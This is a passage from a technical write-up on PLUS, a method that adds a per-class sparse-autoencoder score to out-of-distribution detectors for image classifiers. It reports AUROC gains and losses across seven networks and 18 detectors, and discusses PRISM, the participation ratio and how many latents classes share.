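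Shin and Kim added $z$ to 18 detectors on all seven networks. The average near-OOD AUROC rose in all 126 combinations. The AUROC on SSB-hard also rose every time, and the AUROC on NINCO fell once, by 0.23 points.

The largest gains were on detectors that had failed. ASH, which removes part of the activation before computing the logits, rose from 46.5% to 70.8% on Swin-T, but this was still worse than using the classifier's highest probability, which scored 76.8% without PLUS. Gains were modest for strong detectors. For example, relative Mahalanobis distance rose from 80.0% to 81.5% on ViT-B/16.

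Combining any two detectors often helps, so Shin and Kim also tried adding one of six existing detectors instead of $z$. The average gain from $z$ was larger on every network, though on Wide-ResNet50-2 it was only 3.1 points against 2.9. They then added $z$ to 714 pairs of existing detectors, and near-OOD AUROC rose in every case. So $z$ carries information that those detectors lack. Per-class PCA might provide the same information, but Shin and Kim did not repeat this test with PCA directions.

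The improvement still leaves most near-OOD images undetected at a strict threshold. With Mahalanobis++ on ViT-B/16, the near-OOD FPR95 fell from 65.6% to 63.9%.

The choice of network can matter much more. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), the best combination of network and detector reached an AUROC of 92.7% on SSB-hard. The detector was ViM, which scored 69.4% on Shin and Kim's ViT, or 73.2% with PLUS. Some SSB-hard images also contain objects from familiar classes. The NINCO team checked 400 SSB-hard images and removed every one that contained such objects, which left 208. On these, the best AUROC in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* was 94.4%.

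### Losses on far-OOD images and textures

Adding $z$ raised the AUROC in 321 of 378 comparisons on individual far-OOD sets, and no loss exceeded 1.8 points. The losses matter most for detectors that already performed well. On ViT-B/16, the AUROC of Mahalanobis++ fell from 93.3% to 92.3% on far-OOD images. Its average over all five sets also fell, from 87.9% to 87.8%, despite the near-OOD gain.

Textures was the main weakness. Adding $z$ lowered the AUROC there for nine of the 18 detectors on both ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. Used alone on the transformers, $z$ scored about 74% to 78% on Textures and about 89% on iNaturalist. Shin and Kim's explanation is that close-up photographs of surfaces contain no object or scene, so they deviate little along the directions typical of the predicted class. Deviations outside the 16 directions do not affect $z$. An existing detector such as ViM can help here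 because it measures the part of the activation that PCA discards.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, use both kinds of deviation without an SAE. Their detector, PRISM, joins activations from several layers into one long vector and fits a single PCA subspace for all classes. An image's score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean inside the subspace, multiplied by the squared length of the part of its vector outside the subspace. Rescaling either factor does not change how images rank, so PRISM needs no weight like the 0.5 in PLUS. It had the best average AUROC in their tests on everyday, medical and industrial images. Shin and Kim did not include PRISM among their 18 detectors, so it is unclear whether a separate subspace for each class would improve it.

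### How many directions a class needs

The near-OOD gain grew as Shin and Kim increased the number of directions up to 16. On ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, using two to four directions recovered some far-OOD performance but lost much of the near-OOD gain. Using few directions hurt ResNet-50 more. With two directions, 11 of the 18 detectors became worse on far-OOD images, while with 16 only ASH did.

Shin and Kim relate these differences to the *participation ratio*, which measures how evenly variance is spread over directions. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of all the training activations, it is

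$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Four directions with a variance of 1 each give a ratio of $4^2/4 = 4$. If the variances are 7, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is $10^2/52 \approx 1.9$, because one direction dominates. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the ratio as a soft count of directions. Adding a fifth direction with a variance of 0.01 to the four equal ones raises the ratio only to 4.02, while an ordinary count of directions with any variance would rise to 5. The paper also shows that small samples make the ratio too low. A true value of 100 would measure about 50 on 100 images, but ImageNet's 1.28 million training images make this bias negligible.

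Across the seven networks, cutting the number of directions from 16 to two reduced near-OOD AUROC more where the participation ratio was low, even though a low ratio means that a few directions hold most of the variance. The ratio describes all images together, and the directions that dominate overall need not be the ones that distinguish a class. If many classes share the dominant directions, a class's two most active latents may carry little information specific to that class.

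The overlap between classes gives this idea some support. On ResNet-50, two unrelated classes share on average one of their 16 latents, compared with about 0.1 on ViT-B/16. This is still a conjecture, and with only seven networks, the participation ratio could be a proxy for some other difference between ResNets and newer designs.

### Latents without labels

Shin and Kim use the SAE as a geometric tool that supplies directions for each class. They do not claim that people can interpret the latents. PLUS works equally well if a latent has no describable meaning, and its results are not evidence that the latents correspond to concepts.

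A shared dictionary makes it easy to compare classes. On ViT-B/16, each class and its nearest neighbour share about seven of their 16 latents. Two of the 17 kinds of snake in ImageNet share between five and six on average, while two of the 118 breeds of dog share only about one. Shin and Kim argue that per-class PCA rules out such comparisons because each class gets its own axes, but one can still measure how much two PCA subspaces overlap from the angles between them. An SAE also gives a list of the directions that two classes share, which would be a starting point for finding out what those directions represent.
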